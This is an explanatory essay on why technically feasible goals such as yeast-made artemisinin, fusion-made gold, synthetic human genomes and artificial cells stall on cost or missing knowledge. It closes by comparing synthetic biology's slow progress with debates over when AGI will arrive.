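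The foundation aimed to cut the cost of a course of treatment from $2.40 to "well under a dollar." But by 2012, before the factory opened, the median price of Sanofi's own treatment had already dropped to $0.92, according to Scientific American's *Synthetic Biology's First Malaria Drug Meets Market Resistance* (2016). PATH, the health organization that coordinated the project, said Sanofi would sell its artemisinin at neither profit nor loss, and a PATH poster called the resulting $380 to $420 per kilogram a "comparable price." In 2014 and 2015, a glut pushed plant-derived artemisinin below $250 per kilogram, while Sanofi needed $350 to $400 to break even. Sanofi made no artemisinin in 2015 and arranged to sell the factory to Huvepharma, the Bulgarian company that had been running the fermentation.

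The gap between cost and market price was much smaller for artemisinin than for quinine. Sanofi's cost was about 1.4 to 1.6 times the market price, and at full capacity a subsidy of roughly $6 million to $9 million a year would have covered most of the difference. A treatment takes about half a gram of artemisinin, judging by Scientific American's figures for world demand, so the extra cost was around seven cents a patient. But a donor would have been paying extra for artemisinin when farmers were already supplying too much of it.

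Sanofi had problems besides price. Other drugmakers did not want to buy their main ingredient from a direct competitor. Demand had also leveled off, partly because clinics were testing more patients for malaria before treating them.

Sanofi's factory produced a useful amount of medicine. PATH's *Semi-synthetic artemisinin for malaria treatment* counts 51 million treatments delivered by December 2015, while Scientific American's figure is 39 million. PATH and Keasling say they always meant the yeast as a backup for bad harvests, but Claire Marris, a sociologist who had worked in a synthetic biology center, remembers people in the field constantly talking about a cheap, high-volume replacement for the plant. Even idle, the yeast has some value as a backup, because wormwood growers cannot charge much more than $400 for long if somebody can restart the fermenters. Prashant Yadav, who studies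 the market, thinks the yeast helped stabilize prices somewhat, though he gives more credit to steady demand and long-term purchasing contracts.

In 2016 Huvepharma planned to restart production later that year, but to switch to artemisinin extracted from plants if it could not lower its costs. Keasling still expected production from yeast to outcompete plant extraction eventually.

### Gold from mercury

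Alchemists tried for centuries to turn cheaper metals into gold. Chemists had good reason to call this impossible by chemical means, because chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but can't change the number of protons in the nucleus, and an atom is gold only if it has 79 protons. This barrier holds in principle, but it applies only to chemical methods.

Nuclear reactions do change the number of protons. Mercury has 80, one more than gold. In 1941 the physicists Sherr, Bainbridge and Anderson found that a fast neutron can knock another neutron out of mercury-198, a natural form of mercury. This leaves mercury-197, which decays into ordinary, stable gold with a half-life of 64 hours.

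Gold made in particle accelerators has remained a curiosity because it costs too much to make. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, collisions between lead nuclei produced about 29 picograms of gold over four years as a by-product of other research. At a recent price of $175,000 a kilogram, that gold was worth about half a millionth of a cent. Making a gram at that rate would take 138 billion years, ten times the age of the universe.

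Marathon Fusion, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, wants to get the neutrons from a fusion power plant instead. Its staff proposed the idea in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi, 2025). The plant would fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and release neutrons with more than enough energy for the mercury reaction. It would also need a layer of material that multiplies neutrons, so that it could breed enough tritium to fuel itself. Designers usually choose lead, beryllium or lithium. Mercury-198 could also multiply the neutrons, and would produce gold almost as a by-product.

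In their simulations, a plant makes about two tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat. At $100,000 a kilogram, that gold is worth $200 million, slightly more than the $175 million of electricity the plant would sell. In a follow-up, *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors*, Parisi and Azad (2026) say that gold could triple a plant's revenue instead of doubling it. The higher gold price is enough to explain the change, since two tonnes at $175,000 a kilogram bring in $350 million, twice the revenue from electricity.

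The nuclear reaction is well established, but the rest of the plan is much less certain. Nobody has built a fusion power plant of the size the plan needs, so it faces a knowledge barrier before an economic one. Only a tenth of natural mercury is mercury-198, and the main simulated plant, of 1.5 gigawatts, holds 622 tonnes of it. Parisi and Azad assume that enriched mercury costs roughly $3,000 a kilogram, so the 400 tonnes in their one-gigawatt plant would cost about $1.2 billion. The new gold would be slightly radioactive and would have to be stored for about 7 to 18 years, depending on how strict a standard it had to meet. Rutkowski and colleagues reply that most gold is kept in storage anyway.

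They also argue that the gold market is large enough to support terawatts of fusion power. But one terawatt of heat would yield 2,000 tonnes of gold a year, more than half of what the world's mines produce, so the price would very likely fall.

In October 2026 Marathon Fusion (2026) announced on social media that it had turned mercury into gold the month before, "beating CERN's record by a factor of 10." EconoTimes' *Marathon Fusion Claims Mercury-to-Gold Test, but Gives No Yield* (2026) noted that the company did not say how much gold it had made, at what cost, or what it was comparing. Its current machine produces about one kilowatt of fusion power, a millionth of a gigawatt, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *利用核聚变技术，美初创公司Marathon Fusion宣称实现“水银变黄金”* (2026). Even if that machine ran all year and used its neutrons as efficiently as the simulated plant, it would make two grams of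 gold, worth $350. Marathon's nearer-term goal is to make medical isotopes, which hospitals need in far smaller amounts.

### How a possible goal stalls

The syntheses of B12 and artemisinin stalled because a rival source was cheaper. Tracking only the new method's cost is not enough to forecast when it will become competitive, because the rival's price can fall too. Suppose a synthetic drug costs 1.5 times as much as the natural one and its cost falls 10% a year. If the natural drug's price stays constant, the synthetic drug matches it in just under four years. If the natural drug's price falls 8% a year, this takes about 18 years, and if it falls 10% a year, it never happens.

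A substitute removed most of the demand for quinine. No study of quinine prices would have revealed this in advance, because the army wanted soldiers without malaria, and quinine was one way to achieve that. The people testing the 16,000 other compounds were best placed to foresee it.

The cost per gram of making gold in an accelerator does not fall with scale, because every atom needs its own collision. A thousand times as much gold takes roughly a thousand times as much beam time. Merck could make cortisone cheaper by raising the yield of each step, but no comparable improvement would close the gap between CERN's cost and the price of gold. Fusion might close it, because it is a different route in which buyers of electricity pay for most of the neutrons.

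These four cases, like indigo and cortisone before them, were chosen for how they turned out, so they don't show how often technically possible goals stall. Lists of stalled technologies have the same flaw. They favor famous feats such as the B12 synthesis, which nobody meant to sell, and they depend on when they are compiled. Synthetic indigo would have belonged on such a list in 1890, seven years before its launch. A fair count would require listing every goal first reached in, say, 1950, noting who hoped to sell each result, and following them all for decades.

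## Reading and writing genomes: one cost fell and the other stalled

Since 2001 the cost of reading a human genome has fallen more than 100,000-fold. Writing one, which means building the same DNA from chemicals, is still so hard and expensive that nobody has done it. Both involve the same molecule and often the same laboratories, so they make a fairer comparison than dyes and drugs chosen for how they turned out. The comparison also includes a forecast with a deadline. In 2016 a group of geneticists set out to make the cost of writing genomes fall as the cost of reading them had, a thousandfold within ten years, a period that ended in June 2026.

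DNA has two strands made of four kinds of chemical units called bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. Each base on one strand pairs with a base on the other, so a *base pair* counts as one letter of the DNA sequence. A single copy of the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and most human cells hold two slightly different copies, one from each parent.

### Joining pieces in a computer and in a test tube

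To read DNA, technicians break it into short pieces, a machine determines the order of the bases in each piece, and a computer joins the resulting sequences, called *reads*, where they overlap. The Human Genome Project used a method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger invented in the 1970s. It makes many partial copies of a piece, each ending at a random point, with a dye on the last base whose color identifies that base. The machine sorts the copies by length in a thin tube and records the colors in order, which gives the sequence. Each tube handles one piece at a time.

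The machines that replaced Sanger's method fix millions of pieces of DNA to a surface and copy them all at once, one base per cycle. In most designs each new base gives off light, so a single round of photographs records the latest base on every piece. Doubling the number of pieces doubles the output with little extra work. Reads contain mistakes, but these machines typically read each part of the genome about 30 times, and the computer picks the base that appears in most of the reads.

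Writing DNA begins with short single strands called *oligos*. Chemists build them by adding one base at a time to a growing chain, so the yields multiply, as they did for cortisone. If each addition works 99% of the time, 13% of the chains reach 200 bases without a gap, but only one in 23,000 would reach 1,000. Manufacturers therefore usually stop at around 200 bases and join the oligos into longer pieces. With one error per 1,000 bases, 37% of 1,000-base pieces are perfect, but only one in 22,000 is at 10,000 bases. Suppliers usually put the DNA into bacteria, let the bacteria multiply, and sequence the copies to find a correct one.

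Manufacturers can make oligos in parallel too, by growing thousands of different ones side by side on a chip, or *array*. But someone still has to join them physically in the right order, and a wrong base stays in the product until someone finds it. When a genome is read, a computer joins the pieces, and software can correct a wrong base.

### From $95 million to a few hundred dollars

Scientists at a 1985 workshop expected a human genome project to cost about $100 million, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. In 1988 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed spending $200 million a year for 15 years, or about a dollar per base pair. The project finished two years early, in 2003, for $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

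That sum covers everything Americans did under the project's name, including mapping chromosomes, sequencing other organisms and bioethics research, according to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence alone cost $500 million to $1 billion, and that a second one using 2003 methods would have cost about $50 million. "The cost of a genome" in 2003 could therefore mean any of three figures, the largest more than fifty times the smallest.

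Since 2001 NHGRI has tracked what its own sequencing centers spend. The table uses its figures, as Wetterstrand and LoTempio give them.

| Date | Cost per genome | Average yearly fall since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | – |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | 82% |
| April 2015 | $4,211 | 16% |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | 3.4-fold in six months |
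| May 2022 | $562 | 11% |

Almost all of the fall in dollars came while laboratories were still using Sanger's method, but the fastest proportional fall came after January 2008, when the centers' figures switched to the new machines. The cost of a genome fell more than 900-fold from October 2007, the last figure for Sanger's method, to October 2011. Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of a raw base fell 104-fold, while the cost of a genome fell 21-fold. The fivefold difference arose because the new machines produced shorter reads and NHGRI assumed that they had to cover the genome 30 times instead of six.

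The 2015 drop came instead from running many instruments side by side in Illumina's HiSeq X Ten system, whose chemistry was largely the same as before.

Forecasters who extended the trend from either the start or the end of the period of rapid cost decline would have made large errors. In October 2007, a forecaster who assumed a steady fall of 35% a year would have expected the $1,000 genome in 2028, but the cost came within a few hundred dollars of that in 2015. In October 2011, a forecaster who assumed that the previous four years' rate of decline would continue would have expected a $100 genome by spring 2014, but the cost that April was $4,920.

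### Costs, prices and what they include

NHGRI's cost estimates include labor, chemicals, overhead and the sequencing machines, whose cost is spread over three years. They leave out quality control, the development of better methods, and most of the work of assembling and interpreting the results. NHGRI calculates the cost per genome from the average cost of sequencing a million bases of DNA from any organism. Its estimate for October 2005 is $13.8 million, but the dog genome, which is similar in size and was published that year, cost about $30 million over the life of its project.

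Rob Carlson, an analyst who began collecting figures on DNA in 2000, publishes the best-known series of sequencing and synthesis prices, which can be above or below cost. In a post from around 2014, *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves*, he blamed the flat stretch in sequencing prices mainly on a lack of competition. Illumina's machines produced so much of the world's sequence data that the company effectively set the price, and it had no reason to lower it until a serious rival appeared.

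Rivals to Illumina have since appeared. In February 2026 Element Biosciences announced a machine that reads a genome for $100, half what it costs on Illumina's NovaSeq, according to Human Progress' *San Diego Startup Goes Toe to Toe with Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina* (2026). Ultima Genomics (2025) had already advertised an $80 genome, and in October Ultima Genomics (2026) advertised one for $60.

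These offers do not all cover the same things. Ultima's $80 was based on a price of $0.24 per million reads. At that price, $80 buys 333 million reads, which would need to be about 270 bases long to cover the genome 30 times. The $80 therefore seems to cover only the reads, not labor or the machine. Illumina's TruPath Genome, which distinguishes the two parental copies of most genes, has a list price of $395, including all consumables and the analysis. *迄今最全质量最高的人类基因组序列构建完成* (张, 2026) reports that a complete personal genome, with both copies of every chromosome read from end to end, costs about $5,000. The price of a genome today therefore ranges from $60 to about $5,000, depending on what the buyer wants.

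### The genomes that exist so far

*Genome Project-write* (Boeke, Church and colleagues, 2016) begins its history of synthetic genomes with the poliovirus, which a New York laboratory built in 2002. The table adds later work and the human genome for comparison.

| Genome | Year | Base pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Poliovirus | 2002 | 7,500 |
| *Mycoplasma*, a bacterium | 2010 | 1.05 million |
| *E. coli*, a bacterium | 2019 | 4 million |
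| Baker's yeast, as separate chromosomes | 2025 | 12 million |
| Human | – | 3 billion |

Scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute made the 2010 bacterium by copying a natural genome almost letter for letter. Press reports said the whole project took about 15 years and cost $40 million, or $38 per base pair. Carlson's price for made-to-order genes that year was $0.35 per base, or less than $370,000 for a genome of that size. If the press figure is roughly right, the DNA itself accounted for about 1% of the cost, and nearly all the money went into learning how to join it, move it into a cell and get the cell to live.

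Jef Boeke, a geneticist at New York University, led the yeast project, which had teams in seven countries. In 2016 he and his colleagues thought it might be complete as early as 2017, but the consortium didn't announce the last of the 16 chromosomes until January 2025. The price of DNA had little to do with the delay, since 12 million base pairs would have cost $1.8 million at Carlson's 2014 price.

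The largest synthetic genome grew 140-fold between 2002 and 2010, but only 11-fold in the next 15 years. At that pace, reaching the 3 billion base pairs of a human genome would take another 34 years. This estimate is rough because it rests on only a handful of projects.

### A thousandfold in ten years

Writing in *Science* in June 2016, Boeke and 24 co-authors, including the Harvard geneticist George Church, proposed a sequel to the Human Genome Project (Boeke 2016). The new project's main goal was to cut the cost of engineering and testing large genomes in cells by more than a thousandfold within ten years. The group hoped to launch it that year with $100 million in committed support, and guessed that it would cost less in total than the original's $3 billion.

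They admitted that building a human genome at 2016 prices would cost more than the whole Human Genome Project had. But they expected the new project to make the price fall sharply, "as with the cost of DNA sequencing in HGP-read," their name for the original project.

The history of sequencing supports this less well than it seems. The steepest fall in cost began almost five years after the Human Genome Project ended, with machines that worked on a different principle. Boeke and Church's longer white paper, published that October, also says that the cost of sequencing a genome fell more than a million-fold, from $3 billion to under $1,000. That compares the budget of a whole research program with the cost of one additional genome. A second genome would have cost $50 million in 2003, and by late 2015 the cost had fallen about 40,000-fold from that figure. That is still an enormous fall, and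 NHGRI grants for new sequencing technology helped bring it about, so a publicly funded push to cut costs was a reasonable idea.

GP-write did not raise money on the scale its organizers wanted. In the white paper, they reported one new gift, $250,000 from the software company Autodesk, and asked for four more like it to cover planning and launch, which would have brought the total to $1.25 million. They also mentioned $40 million that the co-authors' laboratories had already spent on related work. The project's list of documents, *Resources*, includes a tally of "related funding" from May 2017, a notice of leadership changes in 2019 and a letter to the community from January 2021, but no announcement that the project had reached $100 million.

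The forecast therefore depended on a condition that was apparently never met, and nobody can know what $100 million would have achieved. Under the roadmap, whole-genome projects were to "shift into high gear" in years five to ten, but after ten years nobody had built even one synthetic human chromosome.

### What a base pair costs now

NHGRI publishes a data series on the cost of sequencing a genome, but nobody publishes a comparable one for engineering and testing a genome, so the thousandfold target can't be checked directly. The price of DNA, one part of the cost of engineering and testing, is easier to track. Carlson puts the price of a made-to-order gene at $1 per base in 2006, $0.15 in 2014, $0.03 in 2016 and $0.02 in 2017. A thousandfold cut from the 2016 price would bring it to $0.00003 per base, or $90,000 for a whole human genome.

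Elegen, a company that sells long pieces of DNA, advertises them for "as low as $0.07 / base pair." That is more than 2,000 times the target and higher than Carlson's figure for 2016. DNA products differ in length and accuracy, so prices have not necessarily risen, but there is no sign of a collapse in this comparison. At $0.07 per base pair, the 3 billion base pairs in one copy of the human genome would cost $210 million, about two million times the $100 cost of reading them. The $210 million would cover only loose pieces of DNA, not assembling them into chromosomes, delivering the chromosomes into cells or testing whether the cells work.

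Short strands, called oligos, are much cheaper. In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), Carlson gives a range of $0.00001 to $0.001 per base for oligos made on arrays, but warns that these prices are hard to determine. At those prices, three billion bases would cost between $30,000 and $3 million. Elegen's price is 70 to 7,000 times higher. Most of the price of long DNA therefore covers joining, checking, and the supplier's overhead and profit, rather than making the strands.

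Even if DNA had been free, biologists would have been far from the 2016 goal of cutting the total cost a thousandfold. At $0.03 per base, the DNA for a human genome would have cost $90 million, about 3% of the $3 billion or more that Boeke and his co-authors thought the whole job would cost. At the 2014 price, the DNA would have been 15% of that total. Biologists also needed much cheaper ways to assemble chromosomes, get them into cells and test them.

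### One chromosome first

The most prominent current effort has a smaller budget and a longer timetable. In 2025 the British foundation Wellcome gave £10 million to the Synthetic Human Genome Project (SynHG), led by Jason Chin of the University of Oxford. According to Wellcome's *Researchers take first steps to creating synthetic human genomes*, the team aims to build one complete human chromosome in five to ten years, and a full genome "is expected to take decades."

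Cheaper DNA would not solve the project's first problem. Scientists assembled the synthetic bacterial genomes inside microbes, but human chromosomes are too large for that, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Transplant of human chromosomes marks first step in genome synthesis project*. Rewriting a chromosome inside a human cell is also risky, because the cell has a second copy and the changes can easily end up in both.

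Chin's team chose to work in mouse stem cells, where a human chromosome has no partner and the cell does not depend on it. They published the first results in *Science* in late 2025. Highfield's *How to Build A Synthetic Human Chromosome* describes the three necessary steps. The researchers moved human chromosomes 4 and 21 into mouse cells intact, moved them back into human cells, and then removed the recipient cell's extra copy, so that each cell again had the normal two. The chromosomes gained few new mutations. Their protective end caps grew longer in the mouse cells but returned to normal length within a few divisions in human cells.

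The chromosomes in this experiment were natural. The next step is to replace their DNA with synthetic sequence while they are in the mouse cell, which nobody has done for a whole chromosome. So a synthetic human genome still faces a knowledge barrier as well as an economic one. For a single small chromosome, the knowledge barrier may be larger. Synthesizing the roughly 47 million base pairs of chromosome 21 would cost $3.3 million at Elegen's price, about a quarter of the grant.

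If writing a whole genome would still cost $3 billion, and the most anyone will pay is Wellcome's £10 million (about $13 million), the cost must fall 230-fold. That would take 15 years if the total cost fell as fast as Carlson's gene price did between 2006 and 2016, about 30% a year. It would take eight years if the cost halved every year, as the 2016 goal required. Highfield thinks a full genome may take "a decade or longer," which is slightly more optimistic than Wellcome's "decades."

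### Chemistry, customers and competitors

Carlson and others have offered several explanations for the stall. One is that the industry still makes oligos by essentially the same chemical process it has used since the 1980s. Around 2014 Carlson wrote that oligos were unlikely to get much cheaper unless someone replaced either that chemistry or the human labor. But manufacturers also use the same chemistry on arrays, where it makes oligos at least 50 times cheaper than the traditional method. The chemistry contributes to the stall indirectly, since it can't make long strands and somebody has to join short ones.

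A second explanation is weak demand. A customer who orders a gene needs it only once, because bacteria or yeast will copy it for almost nothing. Carlson contrasts this with computer chips, where each better device needs more transistors. Sequencing also brings repeat business, since every patient and every tumor is a new job. It also had a rich buyer willing to wait for results in NHGRI, which spent $199 million on its sequencing centers in 2002 alone. According to Carlson, demand for synthetic DNA has grown about as fast as the price has fallen, so total sales have hardly changed in a decade. Flat sales leave the industry with little money for research and little reason to do it.

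Lower prices might increase demand for DNA. One of Carlson's contacts, a very large buyer, said that if prices fell another tenfold, he would stop assembling DNA himself and order all of it ready-made. Carlson was doubtful, because most of the cost of engineering an organism comes from getting the DNA into the cell and testing the result. By his figures, the price then fell 7.5-fold by 2017, yet he reports little growth in sales. That favors his view, though the price fell slightly less than the tenfold drop his contact described.

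The third explanation, too little competition, fits reading better than writing. Sequencing prices stayed flat while Illumina had no serious rival and started falling again when rivals arrived. Gene synthesis has had too many sellers for the size of its market, and most of the companies that once offered it no longer exist. The market for synthesis machines does lack competition. Carlson writes in his 2025 update that no new synthesis instruments, and no relevant performance figures, have come out since 2008. In earlier notes, he writes that nobody sold such machines new for the decade after 2011, but that some may be on sale again. Both can be true if the last new model appeared in 2008 and stayed on sale until 2011, though the claim in the 2025 update may be slightly too strong. He is also sure that companies have improved the machines they build for their own use, which outsiders can't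 buy or measure.

Finally, part of the earlier fall in price came from subsidies. Carlson found that suppliers had often sold DNA for less than it cost to make. Some went bankrupt, and others accepted the loss to attract customers or keep their factories busy. He expects prices to rise from time to time as sellers fail or stop subsidizing their customers. If subsidies account for some of the drop to $0.02, the true cost was higher than the price, and a forecaster who measured progress by price would have been too optimistic.

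Weak demand and the cost of joining oligos and testing the result seem to explain most of the gap. Suppliers already had cheap oligos, but nobody was offering them enough money to solve the joining and testing problems.

### The view from June 2016

Much of this was already public when the proposal came out. Carlson, who co-authored the proposal, had written in a post around 2014 that prices had "stopped falling precipitously" and that no new synthesis machines had appeared for years. He had also written that he had seen no replacement for the old chemistry close to market, and that most of the cost was in integration and testing. The proposal said that assembly, integration and testing would be a large part of the cost.

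The price data could have supported very different forecasts. To fall a thousandfold in ten years, a cost has to halve every year. The gene price fell fivefold between 2014 and 2016, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take under nine years. Over the previous ten years it had fallen 33-fold, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take about 20 years. The price of oligos made by the traditional method had only halved in those ten years, which implies a century. The most optimistic rate was also the most recent, and it came from the period when outsiders would have found it hardest to detect selling below cost.

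A better question in 2016 was whether a replacement method already existed. For sequencing, one existed before the break in 2008. NHGRI's centers began reporting the types of machines they had in 2005, and the institute often collected figures on new models before the centers put them into regular use. A forecaster who followed those reports could not have predicted a 900-fold fall, but would have had good reason to distrust the old 35% trend. In 2016, there was no comparable replacement method for writing genomes.

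Laboratories have used an enzyme to add bases to a DNA strand in a chosen order, and some hope it will eventually make pieces thousands of bases long without joining shorter ones. If that works at scale, the price of long DNA could fall as abruptly as the price of sequencing did. But the more expensive work of building chromosomes and getting cells to survive with them would remain.

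## Building a living cell from scratch: when knowledge is missing, not money

Biologists can write a natural genome by copying a sequence that already exists. Building a living cell from non-living parts also requires knowing how the parts can sustain one another, and nobody has a complete plan for that. No law of nature forbids such a cell, since every bacterium is a living cell made of ordinary molecules. The price of DNA is not the obstacle either. The most lifelike artificial cell so far, announced in July 2026, has a genome of 90,000 base pairs, which would cost about $6,300 at Elegen's advertised price for long DNA. But the cell can't make its own ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, and nobody has yet made a working ribosome from scratch.

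### Copying a cell and designing one

Researchers' standards for success vary in strictness. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* requires an autonomous cell to maintain its own boundary, metabolism and heredity. The cell may take in food, but it can't depend for more than several generations on a specialized ingredient it can't make. *DNA affects the phenotype of fuel-dependent coacervate droplets* also requires Darwinian evolution, in which cells copy themselves with mutations and the fittest spread. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a writer on AI risk, asks for much more in *Bioanchors 2: Electric Bacilli*. His target is an object that can do everything impressive that bacteria do, but that people made very independently of natural bacteria.

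The last condition matters because a copied genome can work without anyone understanding it. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute, which had built the synthetic bacterial genome of 2010, cut a *Mycoplasma* genome from 901 genes to 473. According to *Challenges in observing transcription–translation for bottom-up synthetic biology*, 79 of the remaining genes, about one in six, still have no assigned function, even though the cell needs them.

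The institute has since revived dead bacteria. In *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*, Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues (2026) used a drug to lock together the DNA strands of about ten billion bacteria, which left nearly all of them unable to reproduce. They then inserted a synthetic genome from a related species, and about 25 cells in each experiment came back to life and formed colonies. They call the result the first living synthetic bacterial cell made from non-living parts. But "dead" here means only that the cells could not copy their DNA. Their membranes and ribosomes, which natural bacteria had made, still worked.

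### A cell that divides five times

Kate Adamala's laboratory at the University of Minnesota started from purified molecules instead. Its artificial cell, SpudCell, is a bubble of fatty membrane containing DNA and 36 enzymes. The laboratory feeds it smaller bubbles that carry sugar, lipids and ribosomes from the bacterium *E. coli*. The cell's DNA encodes a surface protein that makes these smaller bubbles fuse with the cell, so the cell grows.

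*For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that cell division had held up the field for years. Natural cells divide with the help of an internal scaffold of protein fibers, which nobody could reproduce. Adamala came across a paper by the biologist Reinhard Lipowsky, who had shown that proteins crowding onto a membrane can bend it until it divides. She adapted his method and left out the scaffold.

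The cells falter after about five divisions. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* gives two possible reasons: the borrowed ribosomes become too dilute, and daughter cells don't inherit every gene. SpudCell's genome is split into seven circles of DNA, and after five generations only about 30% of the cells have all seven. If the proportion lost is the same at every division, about 79% of cells keep the full set each time, and fewer than 1% would still have it after 20 generations.

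SpudCell does not evolve on its own, because the enzyme that copies its DNA makes too few mistakes. Adamala says it is not alive.

Other laboratories are trying to replace the supplies that SpudCell takes in ready-made. In *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis*, Restrepo Sierra, Ramirez Gomez and colleagues (2026) put six genes on one piece of DNA, two for copying it and four for making membrane lipid. At first about 8% of their bubbles did both jobs, and with a purer source of DNA about 30% did. The new lipid was about 0.7% of the total, and perhaps 7% in the best bubbles, whereas a cell needs to add roughly 100% to split into two of its own size. The two processes hardly disturbed each other, but carrying the copying genes on the same DNA lowered the share of bubbles that made lipid from 38% to 18%.

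Ribosomes are probably the hardest part. Each contains more than 50 proteins as well as RNA, and in a bacterium about a third of all ribosomes are making parts for other ribosomes, according to Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*. Mixtures of purified *E. coli* parts can already make several of their other components, including transfer RNAs, which carry the building blocks of proteins. *A self-replicating artificial module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro* still describes getting such a mixture to make its own ribosomes as a challenge.

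All of these projects use parts produced by evolution. *Degradation, Osmosis and the Emergence of Basic Functionalities* (Lin and Pérez-Mercader, 2026) comes closer to Benson-Tilsen's condition. It describes simple cell-like bubbles that reproduce and move in response to chemicals but contain no biochemical compounds. But these bubbles are much further from having the abilities of a bacterium than the cells in the other projects.

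Experts can look at the same results and disagree about how close the field is to building a living cell. Sijbren Otto, a chemist who builds life-like systems from unfamiliar molecules, told Quanta Magazine that the field is "definitely getting quite close" to making a living thing from dead components. Tom Robinson, a physicist who has joined Adamala's research coalition, told Science News that it is "quite far from a working synthetic cell."

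### Two arguments from cells to AI

Benson-Tilsen thinks forecasters of AGI are in the same position without realizing it. They compare AI to a growing child, a student or a new employee, and extrapolate. He objects that these comparisons leave out a large, unknown amount of design work. A bacterium's genome holds ideas that evolution found through an enormous number of trials, and scientists who can read the genome still can't design a different bacterium that uses the same ideas. Some of evolution's work was surely unnecessary, so engineers will have less to do, but they can't tell in advance which parts they can skip.

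Progress on components is therefore hard to interpret. Benson-Tilsen imagines a new lipid that clumps into bubbles, which then split. A video of it would look far more like life than anything made before, but nobody could say how much closer it had brought researchers to building a living cell. He makes a similar point about copying: a cell with a copied genome is alive, and a language model can write some programs, but in both cases the performance is a poor guide to what the makers could design themselves. He claims only that it is very uncertain when AGI will arrive. He does not mean this as reassurance, since he believes AGI would kill everyone and that people should stop trying to build it.

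In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) responds to predictions that AI will soon improve itself at an accelerating rate without human help. He compares this with making self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals, which he considers a more modest problem. Biologists have worked on it for seventy years and have produced many components, but no system in which the components sustain one another. Reactions that work separately can fail when combined. Klainerman grants that AI programs already rewrite parts of their own software and improve algorithms used in their own training, but says they do so toward goals that people set.

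Klainerman cites an old argument by the chemist James Tour, who said in 2017 that researchers would be as far as ever from assembling a cell even if someone gave them all the molecules they wanted. Klainerman's list of recent advances omits SpudCell, which Adamala announced three months before he wrote. SpudCell does not meet Klainerman's standard, because its enzymes and ribosomes are not ordinary chemicals. But it counts against Tour's claim, which was about assembling parts that someone else supplies.

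### Search can find a design that nobody understands

The biggest difference between the two fields is that developers don't design an AI model part by part. They choose a general structure, a body of data and a way of scoring the results, and a training program adjusts billions of numbers to improve the score. Nobody had to write down the rules of English before a model could use them. Many AI researchers conclude from this that general methods with plenty of computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise, which they call the "bitter lesson". Even if the unknown design is as large as Benson-Tilsen fears, people might never have to work it out.

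Biologists can also search by evolving molecules in the laboratory. Restrepo Sierra and colleagues tested every step of one evolutionary cycle. They picked out the bubbles that did both jobs, recovered their DNA and copied it for another round. Benson-Tilsen mentions a method that evolves molecules continuously inside viruses and sometimes beats human designers. But nobody can just use it to make synthetic life, because a search needs a score that rises with partial progress. A SpudCell with half the genes for a ribosome would divide no faster than one with none, and probably more slowly because of the extra DNA. Selecting the fastest dividers would therefore remove the half-finished ribosomes. Evolution had a better signal, survival in the wild over billions of years, but that signal is complex and would take a lot of resources to reproduce. Benson-Tilsen expects poor substitutes to bring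 small gains and miss the deeper ones.

Klainerman asks the same question about science: "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" A *gradient* is the direction in which small changes improve the score. Klainerman doubts that a series of small improvements can lead from one theory to the other.

The strength of this objection depends on the task. A computer can check a proof or test a program, and a person can grade most office work for an hourly wage, so supplying the missing training signal for such tasks is largely a matter of money. The objection is much stronger for inventing a new branch of science, where good judges may need decades to recognize success. Even there it isn't decisive, because training toward one score can also produce abilities that nobody scored. Klainerman accepts that this happens "within a prescribed space of possibilities," but neither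 he nor his opponents can say how large that space is.

AI also gets far more money than synthetic biology. Judging by press reports, the Venter Institute spent about $2.7 million a year on its 2010 bacterium. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers for AI, roughly 100,000 times as much. AI companies can afford to try many routes at once, so the slow progress of synthetic life is weak evidence about how long AI will take. It is also weak evidence that money would not help biologists, because nobody has given them a budget like the Manhattan Project's, and Adamala says her team has taken SpudCell as far as a single laboratory can.

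AI has also reached goals that sceptics could once have set as tests. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The work reportedly used many millions of dollars' worth of computing. Klainerman points out that the solution covers only fluids pushed by a specially designed outside force, though the problem's rules allow this. The system had no finished solution to copy, so the comparison with a copied genome does not explain this result well. Klainerman's main reply is that the question and many of the methods already existed, and that the creative core of mathematics is inventing new concepts.

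Benson-Tilsen defends such replies against the charge of moving the goalposts. In his example, a sceptic under pressure says that artificial life can't yet digest fructose. A few months later someone makes an oil droplet with enzymes that digest it, but the droplet is obviously still not alive. The sceptic had named one visible difference, and removing it made others easier to see. This is a reasonable account of how people learn what they mean by a word, but a sceptic can use it to dismiss any achievement. Klainerman at least names two things that are missing, new theories and self-improvement without human direction, so later events can count against his view.

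### Asking for a method and a price

A forecaster can often tell a knowledge barrier from an economic one by asking specialists to name a method and estimate its cost. The table applies this test to four goals.

| Goal | Method | Price |
|---|---|---|
| DNA for another SpudCell | Order it from a supplier | About $6,300 |
| A synthetic human genome | Known for the DNA, untested for replacing a whole chromosome | $210 million for the DNA alone |
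| A cell that makes its own ribosomes | None that works yet | Nobody can say |
| AGI | Larger training runs, if they are enough | Known for a run, unknown for the goal |

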